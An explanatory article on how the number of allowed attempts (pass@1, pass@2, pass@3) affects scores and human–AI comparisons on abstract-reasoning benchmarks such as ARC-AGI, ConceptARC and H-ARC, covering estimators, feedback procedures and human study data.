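# Pass@1, pass@2 and pass@3 in abstract-reasoning benchmarks: how the number of attempts changes comparisons between AI models and people

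## What counts as an attempt, and how pass rates are computed

Abstract-reasoning benchmarks are collections of puzzles that test whether a person or machine can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The best known is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, since renamed ARC-AGI), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). ConceptARC, a later and easier set, groups its puzzles around simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Researchers usually report results on both as a percentage correct, which they use to rank AI models against each other and against people.

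The percentage depends on how many answers the solver may give. Chollet's 2019 rules allowed three tries at each test grid. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark's yearly contest, now allows two, and some academic groups report results for one. Pass@k, read "pass at k", is the usual notation for the share of puzzles on which at least one of k attempts is correct. An attempt is one answer that the solver submits for scoring.

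Extra attempts help people and language models for different reasons. A person may use another attempt to correct a misreading of the puzzle or a wrongly coloured cell. A language model's output is partly random, so two runs on the same puzzle can give different answers, and k runs amount to k draws from the mix of right and wrong answers the model tends to produce.

### An ARC task and its score

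An ARC task consists of a few example pairs, each with an input grid and an output grid, and one or more test inputs. The solver has to produce the output grid for each test input. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* illustrates the format with a toy task on 2×2 grids. Each non-zero number stands for a colour, 0 is the background, and the slash below separates the top row from the bottom row.

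| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Example 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Example 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

The rule is to fill the grid with the one colour present, so the answer is four 8s. Real tasks are much harder. Their grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible values per cell, and the solver must also work out the output grid's size.

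An attempt counts as correct only if every cell in the output grid is right. A grid with one wrong cell scores zero, the same as a blank one. Some teams also track the share of cells they get right to help them understand how their system fails, but that share doesn't count toward the official score.

Most tasks have a single test input, but a few have two or three, so a solver's score can depend on whether tasks or test outputs are counted. Under Chollet's 2019 rules, a solver gets credit for a task only if every test output is exactly right, and the score is the share of tasks solved. The scoring rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, which cover the 2026 contest, average over test outputs instead. For example, if a solver faces one task with a single test input and another with three, and gets the first task and two of the second task's three outputs right, it scores 50% by tasks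 (1 of 2) and 75% by test outputs (3 of 4). The gap on a real benchmark is far smaller because tasks with several test inputs are rare, but it may fully explain a difference of a point or two between studies.

The choice also affects how much extra attempts help. Suppose a task has two test inputs, and a model solves only the first input on its first run and only the second on its second run. The model has solved the task if it is allowed two attempts at each input, but not if a single run must solve both.

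### From one task's chance of success to a pass rate

Call p the probability that a model solves a particular task on one run, where a run is a fresh execution with no memory of earlier ones. All of k runs fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@k is the average of that quantity over the tasks in the benchmark:

pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]

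With k = 1, this is the average of p, or ordinary accuracy. The value of p depends on both the model and the task, since a task can be easy for one model and nearly impossible for another. Repeating a run gives a new outcome but does not change p.

Pass@k has to be calculated for each task first and then averaged across tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, note that for k above 1, putting the overall accuracy into the formula generally gives a different quantity. Their example of a small population of tasks shows how large the difference can be. The model succeeds with probability 0.2 on three quarters of the tasks and 0.8 on the rest, so its accuracy on one run is 35%. Calculating pass@2 for each task and then averaging gives 0.75 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 51%. Applying the formula to the overall 35% gives 1 − 0.65² =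 57.75%, which is almost seven points too high. When tasks differ in difficulty, using the overall accuracy always gives too high a result, because each further run adds less than the one before.

A reported pass@1 of 35% only limits pass@2 to a range, which makes it harder to compare two published studies. Pass@2 is 35% if the model solves the same 35% of tasks every time, 57.75% if it has a 35% chance on every task, and can be anything in between. Finding the actual value requires results for individual tasks.

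In practice nobody observes p. Evaluators run the model n times on a task, count the c runs that succeed, and estimate pass@k for that task as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run failed.

If only the first of three runs succeeded, then n = 3 and c = 1. For pass@2, k = 2, so the estimate is 1 − C(2, 2) / C(3, 2) = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Counting pairs by hand gives the same result, since two of the three possible pairs (first and second, first and third, second and third) contain the successful run.

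Counting gives 67% here, whereas putting the observed success rate, 1/3, straight into the formula gives 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or 56%. This shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average because it allows the same failed run to be drawn twice. Averaging over many tasks does not remove the error. For a task with p = 0.5, the true pass@2 is 75%. Over many repetitions of a three-run experiment, the counting estimate averages 75%, while the shortcut averages 67%. Because k cannot exceed n, an evaluator who ran each task once cannot estimate pass@2 from those data.

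### Where the metric came from

Pass@k comes from research on automatic code generation. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that translated line-by-line descriptions into C++ code. It measures the system's "success rate at B", the fraction of problems for which the system found an accepted program within B trials. A trial was one call to the compiler plus one execution on the test cases. When a program failed to compile, the system used the error message to guess which line was at fault and tried alternatives there, so earlier trials informed later ones. The best method solved 44.7% of problems within 100 trials.

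In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) called the metric pass@k and credited it to that work, but they counted something different. They drew separate samples (candidate programs) from Codex, an OpenAI model, and called a problem solved if any sample passed its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of code. Drawing exactly k samples per problem gave noisy results, so they drew 200 and used the counting estimate above. They also warned against the shortcut.

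In tests by Chen and colleagues, one version of Codex solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with a single sample. With 100 samples per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of problems. When the team instead chose one of the 100 samples without consulting the tests, by taking the one to which the model gave the highest average probability, that sample was correct for 44.5% of problems. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score when an oracle picks the best of k samples. Programmers often have such an oracle because they can run the tests. An ARC solver can check a rule only against the example pairs, and a rule can fit all of them and still give the wrong test grid.

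The same experiments showed that the best temperature, a setting that controls how widely the samples vary, depends on k. For one mid-sized model it was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred, so the setting that gave the best pass@1 did not give the best pass@100.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Pass@k* that pass@k gives unstable rankings when runs are few. They ran eleven models 80 times on each of four sets of competition mathematics problems, and measured how many runs a ranking needed before it matched the ranking from all 80 runs and stayed matched. On two of the sets, rankings by pass@k (with k of 2, 4 or 8) needed about 70 and 49 runs on average, against 44 and 27 for the Bayesian estimate they propose. On the other two, rankings by pass@k often never reached a lasting match. The comparison is a little unfair to pass@k, because the reference ranking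 is equivalent to ranking by average accuracy over the 80 runs, which is pass@1. Pass@2 can disagree with pass@1 for good reasons, so some of the apparent instability may be a real difference between the two measures. The warning about noise is stronger, because evaluations with one, two or three attempts use far fewer runs than any of these rankings needed.

The other complaint is that k can be too large. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, cautions that too many attempts let faulty reasoning reach the right answer by chance and blur the differences between models. It recommends a k between 2 and 32. ARC's two or three attempts are at the bottom of that range, and a guess is unlikely to match an entire grid, so this concern matters less for ARC than for problems whose answer is a single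 number.

### What a second run adds

A second independent run raises a task's expected score from p to 1 − (1 − p)². The gain, p(1 − p), is the chance that the first run fails and the second succeeds. It is zero for a task that the model always or never solves, and largest, at a quarter, for a task that it solves half the time. The average of p(1 − p) across the benchmark's tasks is the expected gain in the overall score.

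The expected gain from a second run on a task equals the variance of a single run's outcome, so a model gains more the less consistent it is. In an invented example, model A has a 50% chance of solving each task on every run, while model B always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest. B leads 60% to 50% with one run, but A leads 75% to 60% with two and 87.5% to 60% with three. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on how many runs the evaluation protocol allows.

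Inconsistency also makes the score from a single run less certain. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, A's score has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so it will usually fall between 40% and 60%. B scores 60% every time.

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) contains a reversal of this kind. It gave eleven AI models 45 auditing tasks and ran every model eight times on each. Each task required the model to fill in a spreadsheet from a folder of company records. With one run counted per task, Grok 4.6 scored 47% and GPT-6 Astra 44%. With two runs, Grok scored 57% and GPT-6 Astra 58%, and with three, 60% and 65%. This is weak evidence, because with only 45 tasks each one is worth 2.2 points. GPT-6 Astra's lead is therefore less than half a task at two runs and about two tasks at three. Still, the less consistent model caught up, as p(1 − p) predicts.

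More attempts can also erase a lead without reversing it. Milletarì and Kundu tested an open model, Qwen-3.8-27b, on 507 simulated business tasks before and after further training that rewarded successful runs. At pass@1, the trained version led in all five business settings, by 4 to 14.5 points. At five attempts, the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and at twenty the two versions were almost indistinguishable. A plausible explanation is that the training mostly made the model reliable on tasks it could already solve occasionally.

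### The opposite measure: success every time

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any one of k attempts succeeds, so a model can score well even when its results are inconsistent. Where failures have serious consequences, one may want to measure consistency instead. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced pass^k for this. It is the all-k rate, the share of tasks that a model solves in every one of k runs. For a single task it equals pᵏ, and the estimate from n runs with c successes is C(c, k) / C(n, k). In the three-run example above, with one success, the estimated all-2 rate is zero because no pair of runs contains two successes.

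With two runs, a task's all-2 rate is p², which is lower than p by p(1 − p). Its pass@2 is higher than p by the same amount, so the two measures average to pass@1. The table shows the invented models beside the two from the auditing study, whose figures are slightly asymmetric because of rounding.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@3 | all-2 rate | all-3 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (invented) | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
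| Model B (invented) | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 57% | 60% | 38% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 58% | 65% | 29% | 22% |

Grok leads slightly on one run, trails under pass@3, and leads by nine points under the all-3 rate. In the same study, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash show a sharper contrast, despite nearly equal accuracy on one run (29% and 28%). Over eight runs, Kimi solved 58% of the tasks at least once but none every time, while Gemini solved 44% at least once and 18% every time.

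*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, shows how much a model's score can depend on the measure. GLM-5.3-Flash made three attempts at each task in one group of 48, and those 144 attempts gave a pass@3 of 0.542 and an all-3 rate of 0.312. It solved 26 tasks at least once, and 15 of those every time. It solved the other 11 of the 26 once or twice in three attempts, so its pass@1 must lie between 39% and 47%.

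*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a family of measures, G-Pass@k, in which the evaluator sets the share of the k runs that must succeed. The lowest setting gives pass@k and the highest gives the all-k rate. With three runs, the only intermediate setting requires at least two successes, and by that standard Model B is ahead again, 60% to 50%.

### Three procedures under one name

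These calculations assume that runs on a given task are independent, and they may not be. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) analyzes the case where a hidden factor changes the chance of success for all runs together. A model might, for instance, have a 90% chance of solving a task on good days and a 10% chance on bad days, with the two equally common. Its average chance is 50%, so two independent runs would give a pass@2 of 75% and an all-2 rate of 25%. If the evaluator does both runs on the same day, they are more likely to have the same result, so pass@2 falls to 59% and the all-2 rate rises to 41%.

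A more basic problem with ARC is that "pass@2" can refer to procedures in which the second attempt was never meant to be independent. Strictly, the term means two independent runs, and a task counts as solved if either succeeds. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) describe ARC Prize's pass@2 in this strict sense in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*.

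ARC Prize's contest rules require a system to predict exactly two outputs for each test input, and the system scores if either matches. The score doesn't depend on how many runs produced those outputs. A system may generate a thousand candidate grids, compare them, and submit the two it ranks highest, much as OpenAI's o3-preview used many samples to produce its two answers. The k in pass@k therefore counts only submitted answers here.

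Under the 2019 rules, the solver had three trials at each test input and learned after each one whether the answer was right. Chollet explained in a footnote that three tries should be enough to cover slightly ambiguous tasks and slips in entering the grid. The feedback is useful to people, because someone who learns that an answer is wrong can look for the misplaced cell. The same document also sketches a hypothetical program that would search for candidate rules, rank them, and use the top three to produce its grids. Such a program doesn't need the feedback, because its second answer matters only if the first was wrong, and it can choose the second on that assumption.

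The three procedures can give very different scores for the same underlying ability. Suppose that on one task, 40% of a model's candidate answers are right, 50% are one wrong grid, and 10% are another. On a second task, 20% are right, 45% are one wrong grid, and 35% are another. Assume that a solver with feedback never repeats a rejected answer but otherwise chooses in the same proportions, and that the two-answer system draws a very large number of samples and submits the two most common answers.

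| Procedure | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent runs | 64% | 36% |
| Two attempts with feedback | 84% | 47% |
| Two most common of many samples | about 100% | about 0% |

Feedback beats independent runs on both tasks, because independent runs can repeat the same mistake on the second attempt. Submitting the two most common answers from many samples raises a 40% chance of success to near-certainty on the first task but reduces a 20% chance to almost zero on the second. Across a benchmark, the effect depends on how often the right answer is among the model's two most common answers. If the same system could submit only one answer, it would fail the first task almost every time, since the most common grid is wrong. For such a system, the second answer adds far more than p(1 − p).

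A system can also do more before submitting than draw extra samples. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that software from the company Poetiq runs Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a loop of proposing, checking and revising solutions. The software raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the original benchmark, from 31% to 54%, and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. Test-takers may submit two answers per test input, with or without such a loop.

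The procedure also determines whether researchers can later convert a score to a different number of attempts. With independent runs, the counting estimate gives pass@k for every k up to the number of runs. With a record of attempts made with feedback, researchers can compute pass@1 or pass@2 by ignoring later attempts, but they must keep the attempts in order and can't count a person's third try as the first. They can compute a one-answer score from a two-answer submission only if the system marked one answer as its first choice, and even then the system might have chosen a different answer if it had been told it could submit only one.

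## ConceptARC in 2023: three guesses for people and programs

Chollet allowed three trials per test input to cover ambiguous tasks and careless mistakes, but he chose the number by judgement, with little evidence about how people perform. The only human test he reported in *On the Measure of Intelligence* was with three people with high IQs, who between them had solved every task. He wrote that people seemed able to solve most tasks on the first try without practice, and he hoped to collect proper data later.

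Elsewhere in the same document, Chollet treats the three trials as a way to test hypotheses as well as an allowance for slips. He writes that solving a real problem often means forming a hypothesis, testing it and forming another, and that three trials allow this only to an extent. He would have preferred a test in which the solver could ask for new test inputs and get feedback on each answer until its answers were reliably right. The score would then be the amount of feedback the solver needed.

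The first public ARC contest kept the three attempts but dropped the feedback between them. Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, ran it for three months in 2020 with 100 hidden tasks. According to *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023), a program could produce three candidate grids for each test input, and the input counted as solved if any of them was correct. The winning program solved 21% of the tasks and the runner-up 19%. A combination of the two solved about 31%, which suggests that they solved largely different tasks.

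ARC Prize later reported that 49% of the hidden tasks had been solved by at least one competing team. Pooling the guesses of all 914 teams therefore more than doubles the winner's score.

### A benchmark made to be easy for people

Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, all at the Santa Fe Institute, saw two problems with ARC. Many tasks were hard even for people, so the benchmark might not show progress by machines. ARC also did not systematically test the same idea in different settings, so a correct answer was little evidence that the solver had grasped the idea behind the task.

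ConceptARC was their answer to both. They chose 16 concepts, such as "center", "count" and "above and below", and wrote ten tasks for each by hand. Every task has three test inputs, for a total of 480. They gave credit for each test input solved, whereas Chollet's rule would have given credit for a task only if the solver got all three right. That stricter rule can't be applied to the people in the study, because each participant saw only one of a task's three test inputs.

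The researchers recruited 482 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two platforms for paid online work. Most received 17 tasks, 12 of which counted, in a session of about 45 minutes. The first two tasks were for practice and allowed unlimited attempts. Three more were "minimal" tasks, the simplest versions of a concept that the researchers could devise, and served as attention checks.

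Participants could always finish sooner by pretending to fail than by trying, so the researchers removed people who showed signs of not trying. They excluded 55 for giving empty or nonsensical explanations of their solutions and 12 for failing at least two minimal tasks, which left 415 participants. At least eight people attempted each test input, except for one that seven attempted, and the budget prevented a larger sample.

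For each test input, human accuracy is the share of participants who solved it within three attempts. This measures the average participant's performance, whereas a human panel score would credit the whole group if a set number of its members solved the input.

### The three-guess scores

Moskvichev and colleagues gave the same test inputs to the two top programs from the Kaggle contest and to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. The averages below come from their scores for the 16 concepts.

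| Solver | Average | Lowest concept | Highest concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 83% | 97% |
| First-place Kaggle program | 51% | 23% | 77% |
| Second-place Kaggle program | 28% | 3% | 57% |
| GPT-4 at temperature 0 | 19% | 3% | 33% |

People scored higher than the programs on every concept. Their lead over the first-place program was smallest on "extend to boundary" (93% to 77%) and largest on "copy" (94% to 23%).

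The 2023 machine scores are now out of date. *PotARCin* (2026) describes the original ARC benchmark as nearly saturated, and OpenAI's o3 has since scored higher on ConceptARC with one attempt than people did on their first.

The choice of tasks greatly affected the gap between the two Kaggle programs, even with the number of guesses fixed at three. They had finished two points apart on the contest's hidden tasks but were 23 points apart on ConceptARC's easier ones.

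### How each solver got its guesses

People made their attempts one after another. Participants who got a test input right were asked to describe their solution and then moved on to the next task. This implies that they learned whether each answer was right, so these were attempts with feedback, much as Chollet had proposed.

The mistakes people made fit his reasons for allowing more than one attempt. In a sample of errors, Moskvichev and colleagues found many careless ones, such as an output grid one row too large, and many near misses by people who had clearly understood the concept. In one task, a participant copied an object to the right place but also deleted the original. Another attempt could fix errors like these. Other participants gave up and submitted a blank grid or a copy of the input, and further attempts would do little for them. The researchers also found a few ambiguous tasks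 with more than one reasonable answer, where a second attempt lets a solver give a different one.

The Kaggle programs worked by search. The winner had 142 hand-written grid operations, such as rotating a grid or extracting the object with the most coloured cells, and looked for sequences of them that turned every example input into its output. The runner-up had 50 operations and searched with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the more promising sequences. Different sequences can fit all the examples and still produce different grids for the test input. With three guesses, a program could submit three of these grids instead of one.

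A program can also use a spare guess for a default answer. In a few ConceptARC tasks, the correct output is a copy of the test input, and Moskvichev and colleagues note that copying can be a default strategy for the Kaggle programs. A program with three guesses can try copying in place of its third-best candidate, while a program with one guess would have to give up its best.

What three guesses meant for GPT-4 is less clear, because the researchers ran it at temperature 0, the setting at which a model picks the most probable next piece of text at every step. At this setting, a model will nearly always return the same answer to the same prompt. Its chance of success p on each test input is then close to 0 or 1, so the gain from a second run, p(1 − p), is close to zero, and three runs are nearly equivalent to one guess.

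Moskvichev and colleagues state that both people and machines had three guesses. They give the prompt and settings for the GPT-4 test but do not explain how they obtained the second and third answers. If they sent the same prompt each time, GPT-4's 19% is in effect a pass@1 score in a table of three-guess scores. If they instead told the model that it was wrong, the later prompts differed and the answers could differ too.

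### Asking GPT-4 to try again

In a follow-up study later in 2023, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev suspected that the first prompt, which gave GPT-4 little more than the grids, had been too simple. Their new prompt explained the format, listed the kinds of rule that might apply and included one solved example.

After a wrong answer, the researchers sent GPT-4 the message "Your answer does not solve the puzzle. Try again." They then supplied the opening of its reply, an apology and a promise of a better answer, and left the model to fill in the grid. They did this up to twice, for a maximum of three guesses, and counted the test input as solved if any guess was right.

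GPT-4 solved 33% of the 480 test inputs this way, both at temperature 0 and at temperature 0.5. With the earlier prompt it had solved 19% and 25%.

The 33% is not strictly pass@3, because the three guesses were not independent runs. GPT-4's context for the second guess included its first answer and the information that this answer was wrong, so the model could rule out that grid and perhaps the rule behind it. The procedure also requires someone who already knows the solution to reject wrong answers, and a person using the model on a new puzzle would not have that help.

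This may have raised or lowered GPT-4's score compared with three fresh runs. Feedback helps if the model drops the rejected answer and otherwise chooses as before. But unlike in a fresh run, the wrong answer stays in the conversation, and it may lead the model to base its next guess on a slight variation of the same mistaken rule.

The advantage of asking a model to try again is clearer at temperature 0, where fresh runs would add almost nothing. The request changes the prompt, so even a model with no randomness can give a new answer. This may be why temperature made no difference to the overall score in the second study. In the first study, the score was six points higher at the higher temperature, a gain of about 29 test inputs. This would be expected if the researchers had repeated the same prompt, because only randomness could then make the guesses differ. The evidence is weak, though,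 because temperature can also affect the first answer.

Mitchell and colleagues credit the more detailed prompt for GPT-4's improvement between the first study and the second. If GPT-4 effectively had only one guess in the first study because it ran at temperature 0, some of the 14-point rise may have come from the retries instead. GPT-4's scores on its first guess alone would separate the two effects, but the reported scores combine all three guesses.

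One advantage of the retry procedure is that it brought GPT-4's conditions closer to people's than three independent runs would have. People also made their attempts in order and apparently found out when they were wrong. The Kaggle programs differed from both because they got no feedback.

The remaining difference was that people saw coloured grids while GPT-4 read rows of numbers, so Mitchell and colleagues also tested GPT-4V, a version that accepts images. To save money, they used only the 48 test inputs of the minimal tasks. They asked the model to describe the output grid in words and again allowed three guesses. GPT-4V solved 23% with a solved example in the prompt and 25% without one, while the text version solved 69% at temperature 0.

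GPT-4V was quite inconsistent between the two prompts. It solved 11 test inputs with one and 12 with the other, but only seven with both. It solved 16 of the 48, or 33%, with at least one prompt. Pooling the results would mean reporting the best of six guesses, and the score would be eight points higher than with the better prompt alone.

### Whether the count could have closed the gap

With three guesses each, people scored 40 points higher than the first-place Kaggle program and 58 points higher than GPT-4 with the better prompt. The extra guesses raised people's accuracy by 18 points from 73%, a first-attempt figure that Beger and colleagues later calculated from the first study's unpublished data. A machine's first-guess accuracy can't exceed its three-guess accuracy, so if every solver had been held to its first answer, people would still have led the program by at least about 22 points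 and GPT-4 by at least 40.

The lead is less secure on one concept, "above and below", where people solved 69% at the first attempt and the first-place program solved 70% with three guesses. The program could have matched people with one guess only if it almost never needed its second or third. On the other 15 concepts, people's first attempts beat the program's three guesses. Each concept has only 30 test inputs, so a one-point difference is less than a single input.

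Excluding participants could have inflated the human score about as much as the extra attempts did. If all 67 excluded people had solved nothing, including them would lower the three-guess average from 91% to about 78% and the first-attempt average from 73% to about 63%, which is still above the program's 51%. The true effect must be smaller, because the study asked for explanations only after correct answers, so the 55 people who gave bad explanations had solved something. People also led on the minimal tasks when Mitchell and colleagues included all 482 participants. They solved 95% of these tasks, against 81% for the first-place program and 69% for GPT-4.

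So the conclusion that people were far ahead in 2023 does not depend on the number of guesses. The ranking of the machines is less certain. With three guesses, the first-place program beat GPT-4 by 51% to 33%, but the program chose its three candidates in advance, while GPT-4 was told when a guess was wrong before it tried again. If the program's top candidate was right at least as often as its second or third, its one-guess score was between 17% and 51%. GPT-4's was at most 33%. GPT-4 would lead on one guess only if more than a third of the program's successes came from its later candidates and very few of GPT-4's came from retries. That is unlikely, but the published averages do not rule it out.

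## H-ARC: what people gain from a second and a third attempt

The ConceptARC studies counted a task as solved if a person got it right within three attempts, so their published averages do not show what each attempt added. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), a larger study at New York University, reported the attempts separately. It gave the 800 public tasks of the original ARC benchmark to 1,729 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half of these tasks are training tasks, which developers may use to build their systems, and half are evaluation tasks, which are harder.

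Most participants received five tasks, drawn at random from either the training set or the evaluation set. About 12 people tried each training task and about 10 tried each evaluation task. Participants earned $10 for a session that lasted 23 to 29 minutes on average, plus $1 if they had solved one randomly chosen task and described its rule adequately. Tasks had no time limit.

Participants drew the output grid in an editor, submitted it, and learned only whether it was right. They had up to three attempts, as under Chollet's 2019 rules. The researchers noticed early on that about 8% of the incorrect second and third attempts repeated a grid the same person had already submitted. After the first 340 participants, they changed the software to block repeats. The researchers used only the first test input of each task, which slightly inflates the human scores for the few tasks that have more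 than one.

| Attempts allowed | Training tasks | Range | Evaluation tasks | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 57.6–61.5% | 47.8% | 41.6–54.6% |
| Two | 72.6% | 69.7–73.7% | 60.2% | 52.4–65.4% |
| Three | 76.2% | 73.3–77.2% | 64.2% | 55.9–68.9% |

The ranges allow for people who quit early: 90 of 783 participants on the training set and 242 of 946 on the evaluation set. LeGris and colleagues counted the missing tasks first as failures and then as successes, and they consider both extremes unrealistic. On evaluation tasks, the first-attempt score differs by 13 points between the two extremes. The gain from the second attempt is much more certain, at 10.8 points under either extreme and 12.4 in the observed data.

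These figures come from the 2024 preprint. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2025) described the dataset in the journal *Scientific Data*, and papers published since then still use the preprint's averages for the training tasks.

### What the extra attempts fix

The second attempt raised accuracy by 12.7 percentage points on training tasks and 12.4 on evaluation tasks, while the third raised it by only 3.6 and 4.0. People who got an evaluation task wrong on the first attempt solved it on the second about 24% of the time. Those who were wrong twice solved it on the third about 10% of the time. By the third attempt, the people still trying are mostly those who find the task very hard.

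Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, found almost the same pattern. They gave 75 of the training tasks to 220 online participants, also with three attempts and feedback. The second attempt added 13.3 points and the third added 4.0. Together, the two extra attempts added about 17 points in that study, 16 on each set in H-ARC, and 18 on ConceptARC. The gains were similar even though first-attempt accuracy was 48% on ARC's evaluation tasks and 73% on ConceptARC.

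Chollet wanted extra attempts partly to forgive slips in entering the grid, but small slips explain less than half of the gain. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) sorted the 9,449 wrong answers in the H-ARC data. Only 440 were near misses, meaning grids of at least ten cells with the right size and at most two wrong cells. Even if all of these were first attempts and every participant then corrected the slip, near misses would account for only about 4 of the 12.7 points gained on training tasks and 6 of the 12.4 on evaluation tasks. The rest must come from larger repairs, such as correcting the grid's size or finding a new rule.

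The same paper suggests why some people need a new rule after their first attempt. After setting aside near misses, copies and blank grids, the researchers used a language model to search for short programs that reproduce people's remaining wrong answers. They succeeded for about half of them. About a fifth of the reproduced answers matched a rule that fits only some of the examples. In one task, the solver must colour the least common shape red and the others blue. Many people coloured the rightmost shape red instead, which is correct in the first two examples but wrong in the third. Someone who makes this mistake has no reason to doubt the answer until the software rejects it. They can then go back to the examples and find the one that doesn't fit.

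### Why the systems of 2024 gained less

LeGris and colleagues compared the human scores with those of two AI systems from ARC Prize's public leaderboard in 2024. Both systems are now far out of date, but the comparison shows how differently a second attempt can affect the scores of people and machines. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a simple prompt, scored 19.3% with one attempt and 20.7% with two. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built the other system around OpenAI's GPT-4o, and its score rose from 38.5% to 42.0%.

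A second answer let Claude solve two more of the 150 tasks on which it was tested, and let the GPT-4o system solve 14 more of 400. The second answer was correct on about 2% of the tasks Claude first got wrong and 6% of those the GPT-4o system first got wrong, compared with 24% for people. LeGris and colleagues conclude that people are better than machines at learning from minimal feedback and correcting their errors.

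The numbers only weakly support that conclusion, because people received feedback and the preprint describes no step at which either system learned that its first answer was wrong. The GPT-4o system also made most of its corrections before it answered. Melanie Mitchell, one of ConceptARC's creators, describes the procedure in a newsletter post, *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*. GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 programs for each task. The system picked the 12 most promising, showed GPT-4o where their output differed from the example grids, and asked for revisions, which produced another 3,000 programs. It then took a vote among the programs that fitted the examples, and submitted the winning answer first and the runner-up second.

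A later system shows how much a score can improve before the first answer is submitted. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, trained a small image-processing model on ARC tasks alone. With a single view of each evaluation task, the model solved 35.9%. Submitting the most common answer across 510 shifted and rescaled versions of the test grid raised the score to 49.8%, and submitting the second most common answer as well raised it to 54.5%. The vote added about 14 points and the second answer about five, but comparing one answer with two would show only the second gain.

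People's lead over the GPT-4o system in 2024 depended on the number of attempts, because people gained more from a second one. On evaluation tasks, they led by 18 points with two attempts (60.2% to 42.0%) and by nine with one (47.8% to 38.5%). The one-attempt lead shrinks to three points if every missing result counts as a failure.

### One person twice, or two people once

Pass@2 strictly requires two independent runs, which researchers can't get from one person. A person who has seen a task remembers the examples, the rules they considered and the answer they gave. H-ARC participants also knew that this answer was wrong, and most could not submit it again. Waiting a month before the second attempt would weaken the memory but wouldn't make the person equivalent to someone who had never seen the task. Rotating the grids or changing the colours would disguise the task but leave its rule the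 same.

Two different people can make independent first attempts at the same task, however, and the published H-ARC figures are enough to estimate how often at least one of them would succeed. If a share p of people solve a task on their first attempt, two randomly chosen people both fail with probability (1 − p)². The average of this quantity over all tasks depends only on the mean m and standard deviation s of the tasks' success rates:

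chance that at least one of two people succeeds = 1 − [(1 − m)² + s²]

For first attempts at evaluation tasks, m is 0.478 and s is 0.232, so the result is 1 − (0.272 + 0.054), or 67%. This is slightly too low because, with only about ten people per task, some of the spread between tasks is due to chance. Removing that part raises the estimate to just under 70%. The same calculation for training tasks gives 78% to 79%.

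| Task set | One person, one attempt | One person, two attempts | Two people, one attempt each (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 59.9% | 72.6% | 78–79% |
| Evaluation | 47.8% | 60.2% | 67–70% |

A second person adds about 20 points, whereas a second attempt by the same person adds 12 or 13, even though that person gets feedback. This is probably because people differ greatly in ability and effort, so someone who missed the rule the first time is more likely to miss it again than someone else chosen at random.

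These differences are large in the H-ARC data. On the training set, 40.1% of participants solved every task they tried and 8.6% solved none. If everyone had the same 76.2% chance of solving each of five random tasks, about 26% would solve all five and fewer than one in a thousand would solve none. Participants who quit after one or two tasks inflate both observed figures somewhat, because a perfect or zero score is more likely with so few tasks.

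Neither human figure corresponds exactly to two runs of a language model. Both runs use the same model, like two attempts by one person, but the second run has no memory of the first, as if a different person had made it. The human equivalent would be one person who forgot the first attempt before making the second. That person might score below the 60.2% for two real attempts, because they would not know their first answer was wrong, or above it, because they would not be stuck on the first rule they thought of.

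### The "human best" column

Beside each average, LeGris and colleagues list a much higher figure called "human best", which is the share of tasks that at least one participant solved. On evaluation tasks it is 95.8% with one attempt, 97.8% with two and 98.8% with three. Despite the label, no individual achieved these scores, and none could have, since most people saw only five tasks.

The one-attempt figure is close to a pass@10 in which each of the ten attempts comes from a different person, so it depends on how many people tried each task. LeGris and colleagues acknowledge that it would be higher with 1,000 people per task. Giving each person more attempts hardly changes it, because a task that one person gets wrong on the first attempt has usually been solved by someone else on theirs.

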